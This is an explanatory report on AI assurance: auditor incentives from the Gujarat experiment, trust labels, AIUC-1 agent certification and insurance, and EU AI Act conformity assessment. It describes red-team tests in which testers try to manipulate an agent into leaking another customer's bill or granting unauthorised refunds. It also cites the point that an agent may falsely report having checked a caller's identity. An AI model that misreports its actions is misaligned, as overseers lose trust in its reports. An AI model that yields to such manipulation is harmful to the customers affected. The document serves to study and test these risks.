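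The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

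However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator closed plants, cut off their power or threatened to do so in over 70% of cases where emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants risked severe penalties for a bad result.

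### What carries over to AI vendors

Most AI vendors choose and pay their certifiers, just as Gujarat's plants did. The 29% rate of false reports in Gujarat can't be applied to AI certificates, because the regulator there barely reviewed the reports, while accredited certifiers face some supervision and may have valuable reputations to protect. But the experiment shows that the same auditor can be honest under one set of rules and dishonest under another, so expelling a few bad firms may not be enough.

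Copying only one of the four changes may not produce the same result in an AI scheme, because Duflo and colleagues tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee without back-checks can take the money and still report inaccurately, and one who faces back-checks but still depends on clients for work has a reason to remain lenient.

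Back-checks are generally harder for AI, but some would be just as easy. The colleges could return to the same pipe and measure the same chemical by the same method. Similarly, a second auditor could draw a new sample of Tarn's updates and look for the signatures, or recalculate the rates at which Ostler's hiring tool recommends older and younger applicants. These records may be even easier to recheck than waste water, provided nobody has edited them.

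A model's behaviour is less stable. Suppose Tarn's agent grants an unauthorised refund in 2% of attempts, and two honest auditors each make 200 attempts. Each should expect about four failures, but one could find one and the other eight. A fair back-check would need many more attempts, an unchanged copy of the product, and an allowance for chance.

Many other controls are open to interpretation. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether Ostler's impact assessment is thorough or superficial. If their pay depended on agreeing, they would have a reason to guess each other's opinions instead of giving their own. A scheme could limit back-checks to facts, such as whether Ostler assessed the tool before launch, but then auditors might neglect the questions that require judgement.

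Random assignment also needs somebody with the power to impose it. Gujarat's regulator could tell plants which auditor to use, but an AI vendor that dislikes its assigned certifier can usually choose another voluntary scheme. Microsoft has more power over its suppliers because they want its business. It could collect a fee from each supplier, assign the assessors itself and pay some of them to repeat others' work. Duflo and colleagues suggest letting auditors keep a client for several years when learning about the client takes a long time, and assessors of complicated AI systems might need the same arrangement. Another option is an assessor who loses money when a product fails, as an insurer does.

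### Whether labels make people trust AI

A label can persuade people whether or not the product deserves the label. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job through MyJob, an AI system that decides whom to interview. Some saw a label certifying that the system was trustworthy. In the first experiment (128 participants), the label raised people's stated intention to use the system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the third (846 participants), which also covered low-stakes systems such as a music recommender, the increase was roughly 0.6 points. People also trusted unlabelled systems less after seeing a labelled one, which could hurt a good vendor that cannot afford certification.

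MyJob is fictional, and the participants' only evidence of its quality was the label and a statement that experts had checked it. The experiments therefore show that a label can raise trust, but not that the trust is justified.

Other researchers found much weaker effects. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance with an automated adviser. The adviser had either no assurance, certification from a reliable agency, or a mathematical proof that it took their preferences into account. Trust hardly differed between the groups. It changed substantially once people heard whether their investment had succeeded, which is a poor way to judge an adviser, since sound investments can lose money. Tausch and colleagues mention a theory that labels only help products that people already distrust. That might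 explain the result for MyJob, but the label also worked for the music recommender.

People's stated trust may not match their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the system but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

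These participants were ordinary users, and a company's purchasing staff might be more careful, especially if they read the report behind the badge. To test whether a label helps, researchers would have to offer people a mix of reliable and unreliable products, label them with a known error rate, and see whether people choose better. When 90% of unreliable vendors pass, a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence by about one percentage point, and a certificate that raises it much more has misled her.

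### Ten ways to vouch for AI

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI needs a more visible certificate. They rated ten existing instruments, from voluntary principles to laws, on seven dimensions.

| Instrument | Evidence of impact | Assurance | Coverage of the life cycle | Signal to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
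| OECD's AI principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
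| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification scheme | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Companies' own responsible-AI tools | Partial | None | Partial | None |

They conclude that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves, and that only the Swiss label gives the market a strong signal. They propose an independent, tiered certificate whose higher tiers would require better evidence of good results. Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, they rate ISO/IEC 42001's signal to the market as "None", which seems too harsh because Microsoft accepts that certificate from its AI suppliers.

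A larger problem is that a signal can be strong without being accurate. TRUSTe's seal appeared on eBay's registration page, where every new user could see it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose safeguards, including assessors with no ties to the AI industry and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. But they also hope that large buyers will make the certificate almost compulsory, as happened with SOC 2, which would make it more valuable to careless vendors too. If it became worth $100,000 a year, the careless vendor in the earlier example would be willing to spend $80,000 to get it. Buyers would benefit if the vendor spent that money on real controls, but a vendor that could still get certified for $10,000 would have no reason to build them.

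## AIUC-1: certifying and insuring AI agents

In Gujarat, the researchers paid auditors more for accurate readings. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, hopes that insurance will give assessors of AI a similar reason to be careful. It certifies AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or making refunds, and sells insurance against the losses they cause. If AIUC certifies and insures a bad agent, it may have to pay for the resulting losses.

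AIUC announced its first $15 million from investors in *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025). In *AIUC $40m* (September 2026), Neely put the amount raised at $40 million. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says the company's standard, AIUC-1, is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". AIUC certifies a particular agent after testers have attacked it, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system.

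### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the 15 July release of AIUC-1, which has 51 requirements in six areas. The requirements for Tarn's customer-service agent would include the following.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
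| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one supplier's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test whether people can manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Stop the agent from giving medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Block refunds that exceed the agent's authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent the agent from helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

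The requirements that apply depend on what the agent can do, how the vendor built it and where it will work. Tarn could ignore the requirement on writing secure code because its agent doesn't write code. Other requirements are optional for every vendor, including those on flagging risky outputs for human review and on monitoring outputs across all the vendor's risk categories. Unfortunately, this means a vendor can get certified without meeting the monitoring requirement, even though monitoring of real use can be the strongest evidence it has.

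Each requirement also has core controls and supplemental ones. To prevent unauthorised refunds, Tarn has to restrict the agent to approved tools, cap the value or number of its transactions, and log every use of a tool. Human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental. Tarn could therefore let its agent refund £20 without human approval, but it would need a cap to stop the agent from refunding £200.

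The two requirements on society are easier to meet. Their core controls are the model developer's own test results for dangerous capabilities, so Tarn could mostly rely on the developer's documents. A small company can't sensibly test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but this part of the certificate rests on evidence from a company that AIUC has not certified.

AIUC-1 is stricter than Tarn's release gate, which applies only to a "model update". Under AIUC-1, Tarn would have to name a person to approve each important kind of change, including a new model, a material change to the agent's standing instructions, and the removal of a guardrail. It would also have to test these changes before release. Other changes count if they have a material effect; AIUC's example is a 10% change in evaluation results. The instruction that made Claude Code worse in 2026 lowered one evaluation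 result by only 3%, so a vendor that relied on the 10% figure could miss a similar problem unless it recognised that the new instruction was itself a material change.

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. myctrl.tools' *Prevent cross-customer data exposure* reproduces one requirement as it stood in an earlier release, when it applied only if a vendor combined data from several sources. The July version has no such limit. Frequent updates help a standard keep up with new attacks, but they also mean two valid certificates may rest on different rules, so buyers should ask which release the assessors used.

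### How an agent gets certified

The Cloud Security Alliance describes four steps to certification. AIUC first compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard. It then works with the vendor to fill the gaps, which can include updating policies and building technical controls. Next, it tests the agent in production for problems such as invented answers, leaked data, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material an agent reads. Finally, an outside firm accredited by AIUC conducts an audit. AIUC reviews all the material and decides whether to issue the certificate.

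The auditor examines how the vendor runs the agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's share of the work as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. If Tarn's policy caps refunds at £20, the auditor can check whether the software enforces that cap.

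After certification, the auditors review the controls once a year, but testers attack the agent every quarter. Six of the requirements call for outside tests at least quarterly. These tests cover manipulation by attackers, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's job, invented answers, misuse of tools, and any other serious risks the vendor has identified. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test is sure to catch it, it will go undetected for six and a half weeks on average, compared with 26 weeks if tests were annual.

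These tests would also make it harder to do what DeepDelver accused Delve of. A compliance company can fill in an auditor's conclusions before anyone has examined the customer, but AIUC has to run the agent to get genuine results, though it could still invent results or let someone tamper with them. Every certificate also depends on one company's testing, so a weakness in its methods could affect them all.

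### Testing whether an agent leaks a bill

Suppose Tarn worries that its agent will show one household's bill to another. AIUC-1 requires vendors to limit an agent's data access based on its task and the user, and to prevent personal data from leaking through its outputs and logs. A separate requirement covers leaks between the vendor's customers, such as from one electricity supplier to another.

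For the second of these, myctrl.tools' *Prevent PII leakage* lists a screenshot of filtering code as typical evidence in an earlier release. A filter can recognise an address but can't easily determine whether it belongs to the person asking. Tarn's better control is to let the agent look up only the account of a caller who has passed an identity check. The billing system will then reject a request for a neighbour's bill, even if someone persuades the agent to make it.

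| Step | At Tarn |
|---|---|
| Control | The billing system returns only the verified caller's account, and a filter removes personal details from logs |
| Auditor's check | The live settings match Tarn's policy, and a sample of logs contains no lookups of other accounts |
| Test | Testers create two dummy households, log in as one and try 1,000 times to get the other's details |
| Pass condition | No disclosures |
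| Record | The versions of the model, instructions and tools; the date; every attempt and result; any fixes and retests |

Tarn set the pass condition, because the July release doesn't include one. Zero disclosures in 1,000 attempts is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the agent might leak about 30 bills if people made 10,000 similar attempts in a year. Real attackers might also do better than the testers, since they can keep refining a method that nearly worked.

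Suppose the agent leaks three bills in the first round, all through its telephone version. Tarn fixes the identity check, and the agent passes a second round. The certificate would be the same as if the agent had passed the first time, so the electricity supplier should ask for the full test report. The supplier might then use only the chat version until the telephone version has passed another quarterly test.

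The record should show what the agent did, including which tools it used and what data came back. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board not to rely on the agent's explanation of its reasoning, because a model's stated reasons may differ from how it reached its answer. For example, an agent might say it had checked the caller's identity when the log shows no such check.

### Who has a certificate

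Fin's *Sunday Edition #13* announced that Fin, the customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, had passed AIUC-1 certification. The announcement refers to independent auditing and quarterly adversarial tests. KPMG announced that its US firm was the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. The software company BlackLine followed in November 2026 and called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the certificate, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). These categories are so narrow that many other companies could also claim to be first in theirs.

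Fieldguide sells software to accounting and advisory firms. Its AIUC-1 certificate covers its Field Agents, which work on those firms' client engagements (Fieldguide, 2026). Schellman carried out the audit. The certificate may not cover other AI features in Fieldguide's software or agents that Fieldguide releases later.

Fieldguide also says that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in this high-stakes work. AIUC was more cautious when it told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular bank has set the product up properly. The same applies to Tarn's customers. If AIUC tests the agent with a £20 refund limit and a supplier later raises it to £500, the supplier will be using an agent that nobody has tested at that limit.

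### What insurance could add

Some insurers are starting to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, according to AIUC's representatives on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. Vendors may therefore need separate cover. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) explains that a vendor can pair AIUC-1 with AI-specific insurance. Neely describes an underwriter that prices the risk of jailbreaks, hallucinations and data leaks into the premium.

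A certificate could lower that premium if it gave the insurer good reason to expect fewer losses. Suppose an insurer thinks an uncertified agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a £500,000 loss, and a certified one has a 2% chance. The expected annual losses are £20,000 and £10,000. If the insurer adds 50% for its costs and profit, the premiums are £30,000 and £15,000. Tarn would save £15,000 a year, which might pay for some or all of the certification.

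The electricity supplier should find out what the policy covers. If the agent grants 5,000 refunds of £200 over a weekend when each should have been £20, the supplier loses £900,000. The payout may depend on whether Tarn is legally liable to the supplier, whether the policy covers mistakes as well as attacks, and how high its limit is. The insurer might also refuse to pay if Tarn had changed the agent since its last test. Neely sensibly advises company directors to ask who insures the vendor's agents and what the insurer excluded.

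Claims data could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Insurance moves* that one in five insured businesses has already filed an AI-related claim, but this figure doesn't separate certified agents from others or large losses from small ones. If certified agents had a 1% chance of a claim each year and similar uncertified agents 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year.

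AIUC's representatives argue that old loss data quickly becomes obsolete as models evolve. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with an AIUC co-founder and an auditor from Schellman, also discusses synthetic loss data, or estimates from simulated losses. Simulations let an insurer set a price before it has much real loss data, but the price depends on the assumptions behind them. For example, if the simulated attackers are less inventive than real ones, the premium will be too low.

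### Whether an insurer will test honestly

When a website with TRUSTe's privacy seal behaved badly, internet users suffered most of the harm. An insurer that certified the same site might have to pay some of the users' claims. Unlike most other certifiers, it would therefore have a financial reason to test thoroughly, retest after changes, and help the vendor prevent losses.

Its force depends on how much of the risk the certifier carries. Suppose AIUC earns £30,000 from certifying an agent, and a careless vendor's insured losses are likely to exceed its premiums by £80,000. If AIUC bears all the losses, it will lose £50,000 overall on this vendor. But insurers often share risks, and a company can arrange policies whose claims others pay. If AIUC bears only 10% of the excess losses, it will lose £8,000 on the insurance and still make £22,000 overall. If the vendor buys the certificate without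 the insurance, AIUC will keep the whole £30,000.

AIUC's reputation would also be at stake, since other insurers might stop backing its policies after a run of bad results, but that penalty is weaker and slower than if AIUC had to pay the claims itself. A buyer who finds the insurance argument persuasive should ask whether the vendor bought cover, who will pay the claims, and how much of the loss AIUC will bear.

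Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay for. If Tarn's agent shows a man's overdue bill to his neighbour, the man may be badly embarrassed but never make a claim. An insurer can insure a poor agent at a higher premium, which protects the insurer but not the people who use the agent. In that case a buyer would learn more from the premium than from the certificate. Neely goes further and argues that "the premium becomes the audit". This would be true only if buyers could see the premiums and compare policies with similar limits and exclusions.

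One failure could also lead to many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a £1 million loss in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of five or more losses is about 1 in 290. If all 100 agents use the same model and a fault in it would affect them all, there might instead be a 1% chance of losing £100 million. The average loss is the same, but in the second case a small insurer might go bankrupt and be unable to pay for its mistake. In its comments to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC raises a related concern and recommends tracking how many institutions depend on a common model or platform.

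AIUC's other roles make the problem harder. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and has an interest in selling insurance. *What to Make of AIUC-1* adds that the vendor chooses both the auditor and the agent to be certified. AIUC also helps vendors fill their gaps before it tests them, which raises the same concern that led to the ban on consulting by ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, although that ban doesn't apply to AIUC-1.

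There are some safeguards. The outside auditors have their own reputations to protect, and KPMG says that the standard's consortium includes more than 250 security leaders from large companies. Leaders whose employers buy AI agents should want strict rules. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, and it warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". But disclosing the interest doesn't remove it, and the warning also applies to AIUC's own tests.

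AIUC could do more about this than most certifiers can, because it accredits every AIUC-1 auditor. It could assign auditors to vendors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and pay them from a common fund. It could also leave the gap-filling to someone else and have an outside laboratory repeat a random share of its tests. AIUC-1 currently offers better evidence of how an agent behaves than a management-system certificate does, because someone has tested the agent by attacking it, but buyers have to place more trust in a single company.

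### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of AI's business risks. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining these two existing kinds of assurance.

The SOC 2 half concerns the vendor's controls over its information systems. At Tarn, an accountant might check whether former employees lost their access on time and whether software changes went through the approved process. The AIUC-1 half concerns the agent and the controls specific to it. Testers would try to get the agent to reveal another household's bill or issue an unauthorised refund, and an auditor would check the limits on the agent's tools. A vendor can do well in one half and badly in the other. For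 example, Tarn might remove every former employee's account within an hour but sell an agent that strangers can persuade to issue an unauthorised £200 refund.

The combination should save buyers some work, and it fills the gap that the SOC 2 criteria leave on AI. Those criteria may also change, as the AICPA opened a public consultation on proposed revisions later in October, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). But "comprehensive" is too strong a word for the combination, because the result still depends on which SOC 2 categories and optional AIUC-1 requirements the vendor chooses. The AICPA also now has its own reason to want AIUC-1 to succeed.

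Buyers should also check that the SOC 2 report and AIUC's tests cover the same product and dates. Tarn's SOC 2 report covers a period before Tarn launched its telephone agent. If AIUC tested that agent in September, Tarn could present both documents together, but no accountant would have examined the controls behind the agent.

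## The EU AI Act: quality management as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems in the EU to run a quality management system, and authorities will be able to fine those that don't. By contrast, Workday chose to be certified, and Tarn can ignore AIUC-1 unless a customer asks for it.

### Who has the duty, and from when

The Act calls the company that sells an AI system under its own name the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". It applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026), so it covers an American company that sells hiring software in Germany.

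A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. Ostler's résumé tool is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. Tarn's agent probably isn't, because answering questions about bills is not on the list, but it could become high-risk if it started judging customers' creditworthiness before moving their payment dates.

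The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The text of the Omnibus, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing compliance. The Omnibus also largely removes machinery from the Act's direct scope, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

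Most systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Ostler could therefore keep selling an old version without a quality management system, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

### Article 17, item by item

Article 17 lists 13 things that the quality management system must include, all of them documented in written policies, procedures and instructions.

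| | Article 17 requires | Ostler might have |
|---|---|---|
| a | A strategy for complying with the Act, including how to manage changes to the system | A rule on which changes need a new assessment |
| b | Methods for designing the system and verifying the design | A review of which parts of a résumé the model may use |
| c | Methods for development and quality control | Approval of each training run |
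| d | Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | A bias test before each release and every month afterwards |
| e | The technical standards it will apply, and a way to fill any gaps | Its own method for measuring accuracy where no standard exists |
| f | Procedures for managing data | Records of where the training résumés came from and who labelled them |
| g | A risk management system | The risk register, with an owner for the age risk |
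| h | Monitoring after sale | Selection rates from each customer |
| i | Procedures for reporting serious incidents | A manager who decides what to report, and a deputy |
| j | Communication with authorities, customers and others | A named contact for regulators |
| k | Record-keeping | An archive of documents and test results |
| l | Management of resources, including security of supply | A plan in case the developer of a rented model withdraws it |
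| m | An accountability framework | A list of who is responsible for each item, including senior managers |

A company with a good ISO/IEC 42001 system would already have much of the quality management system the Act requires. Small providers may use a simpler one, as long as they achieve the required level of protection.

Several items depend on duties elsewhere in the Act. Before Ostler sells the tool, it must write technical documentation that explains the tool's purpose, design, data and tests. The documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and the tool's accuracy for the specific groups it will be used on. That is more than Microsoft now asks of its suppliers. Ostler must keep the documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market. The Omnibus simplifies the documentation for smaller companies.

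To test for racial bias, Ostler may need data on race, which EU privacy law gives extra protection. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow tight safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

The tool must also record events automatically while it runs. Ostler must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be short for a hiring tool. Mobley sued Workday over rejections going back more than five years, and nobody could use deleted logs to support or refute such a claim.

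After the sale, Ostler must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs, under a plan included in the technical documentation. This monitoring might have exposed the gap at the bank that did not show in Ostler's combined figures. If the gap amounted to unlawful discrimination, it could be a "serious incident", a term that covers breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious harm to health. Ostler would have to tell the national authority as soon as it established a likely link between the incident and its tool, and no more than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Ostler currently gives its product manager 30 days to investigate a bad result, so it could miss the legal deadline while following its own procedure.

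### Two routes to conformity

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies, and attach the same CE mark that appears on toys and kettles. The Act has two main procedures for the conformity assessment.

Under internal control, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then uses the technical documentation to assess the AI system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it checks that its development process and monitoring plan for the system match the documentation.

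Under the other procedure, the provider applies to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can get access to the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. If these checks are not enough, it can demand access to the model itself. It then issues certificates, returns for periodic audits, and must approve certain later changes.

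| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit | Internal control |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | Notified body |
| AI in regulated products | The procedure in that product's own law, which often involves a notified body |

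Ostler can therefore assess its own hiring tool, even if it follows no published standard. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers were experienced in product safety and the risks here were different. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may later extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses if notified bodies have enough capacity.

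Whichever procedure applies, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The rule covers the whole system, so new instructions to an unchanged model could count.

### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard. Commission officials attend the drafting committee's meetings but don't write the text, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. After the standards bodies publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

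From then on it is a harmonised standard with legal effect. A provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may comply in another way, but it then has to justify its method.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. Its requirements also differ from those of Article 17. Ostler could accept a remaining risk of age bias and keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act, and a manager cannot waive the Act's requirements by accepting the risk.

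CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote their own quality management standard, prEN 18286, and released the draft for comment in October 2025. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the draft turns Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation and the system's life cycle that companies can implement and audit. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, points out that "quality" here means compliance. In a general quality standard, it would also include customer satisfaction, and Ostler's customers are employers, not the applicants the law protects.

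CEN and CENELEC adopted the draft as a standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was the first harmonised standard under the Act and, as of October, the only one. The others are still in development, although the Commission requested them in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025.

EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, so Ostler cannot use it to find out how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to measure bias. The European Commission's 2025 request for standards describes the presumption of conformity in terms of Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system itself, whereas Smith writes that the draft was intended to give a presumption for Article 17. A provider that plans to rely on EN 18286 should therefore check what the October decision covers. The standards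 on the AI systems themselves are missing, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that EN 18286 "changes everything" is premature.

Who writes the standards matters because they will settle much of what the law means in practice. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped with EN 18286 and welcomed it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on 27 November for more openness in how these standards are developed.

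### A self-assessment of an emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried assessing their own system, a rebuilt version of the software in the art installation RIOT. In RIOT, a webcam reads a viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with the viewer's emotions. The model sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise.

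Autischer and colleagues used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each subject, the assessor gathers documents, technical data and test results, and uses them to argue that the system is trustworthy. Autischer and colleagues assessed only reliability and fairness. They had rated other subjects as equally risky, but ran out of time to assess them.

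The first version of the model was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Further tests showed that it gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.386 for four options, so it was rating all four emotions as almost equally likely. This was not apparent from the documents, which reported accuracy. No one could check fairness either, because the images had no information on age, sex or race.

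Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added a third set of photographs, and used another AI tool to label the people in them by age, sex and race. They also tested the model on dark or blurred photographs and on partly covered faces.

| Result | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 70% and 66% |
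| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American people | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 46% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not measured | 55% |

They concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for both subjects. The exercise exposed faults that the old documents had hidden, led the developers to fix several of them, and produced much of the documentation.

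The pass is less convincing. The minimum for overall accuracy was 60%, but the model misread the emotions of people over 70 more than half the time. Autischer and colleagues disclose this, explaining that they found no more training data and that older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the model would need to be fixed before it could be certified for other uses. Yet in their final assessment, they call the demographic gaps acceptable in every category they tested. An outside assessor might have accepted the same explanation, but would probably have limited the pass to people under 70.

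An outsider might also have questioned the confidence figures. A model that is 79% confident should be right about 79% of the time, but this one was right 68% of the time. If 79% is the average confidence over all the test images, the model went from very underconfident to somewhat overconfident, and the assessment counted the whole change as an improvement. The two accuracy figures are also not strictly comparable, because the developers tested the improved model on a different mix of photographs.

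Even a perfect score would not have satisfied the Act. Fraunhofer wrote the catalogue before the Act was final, and it is not a harmonised standard. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a provider would also need a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. In fact, their example is one of the few Annex III systems that may need a notified body. The Act treats emotion recognition as biometrics, so a provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards for the system's technical requirements. None exist yet. (Using emotion recognition at work or in schools has been illegal since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.)

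### Whether providers should assess themselves

Self-assessment is cheaper and usually faster than assessment by a notified body, which can take months for medical devices. MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's trade association, complains in *New EU rules* (2026) that assessments are unpredictable and inconsistent. An EU regulation of May 2026 now sets time limits, but Mondaq reports that notified bodies still have 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, and 120 days to audit the quality management system. That is about five months, not counting any review of the product itself, and an AI vendor might change its model several times in that period.

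Providers also know their systems best. Autischer and colleagues could look inside the model, find the cause of a fault and rebuild the model, whereas an outside assessor who is barred from consulting can only report the fault and reassess the system later.

The other argument for self-assessment is legal liability. A provider that signs a false declaration can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can order it to withdraw the product. They can also demand its documentation, so the provider has to have its evidence ready to show them.

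But for a small company, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If Ostler's turnover is €10 million, the largest possible fine is €300,000. If it thinks it has a 2% chance each year of being fined that much, the expected cost is €6,000 a year. That would not persuade a careless company to spend €50,000 on better data. The prospect of withdrawal or a lawsuit might, but only if somebody is likely to discover the problem, and rejected applicants rarely see enough to do so.

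The main advantage of a notified body is its access to evidence. If it needed data or test results to assess a system, it could refuse the certificate until it got them. In the Workday case, by contrast, a court let the company keep its bias tests secret from the people suing it. But providers choose and pay their notified body, as the Gujarat plants did with their auditors. An assessor that relies on documents could also miss faults like those left out of the original paperwork in the emotion study.

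The Act's division between the two procedures is odd, because an art installation that reads visitors' faces may need an outside assessor while a tool that screens thousands of job applicants doesn't. The lack of assessors was a fair reason to start cautiously, but it doesn't justify letting providers assess their own hiring tools permanently. A full outside assessment of every hiring tool might be too slow and expensive. The Commission could instead seek a narrower rule that requires an outsider to repeat the provider's accuracy and bias tests on data the provider has not seen. The provider could still assess its own procedures, which it knows best.

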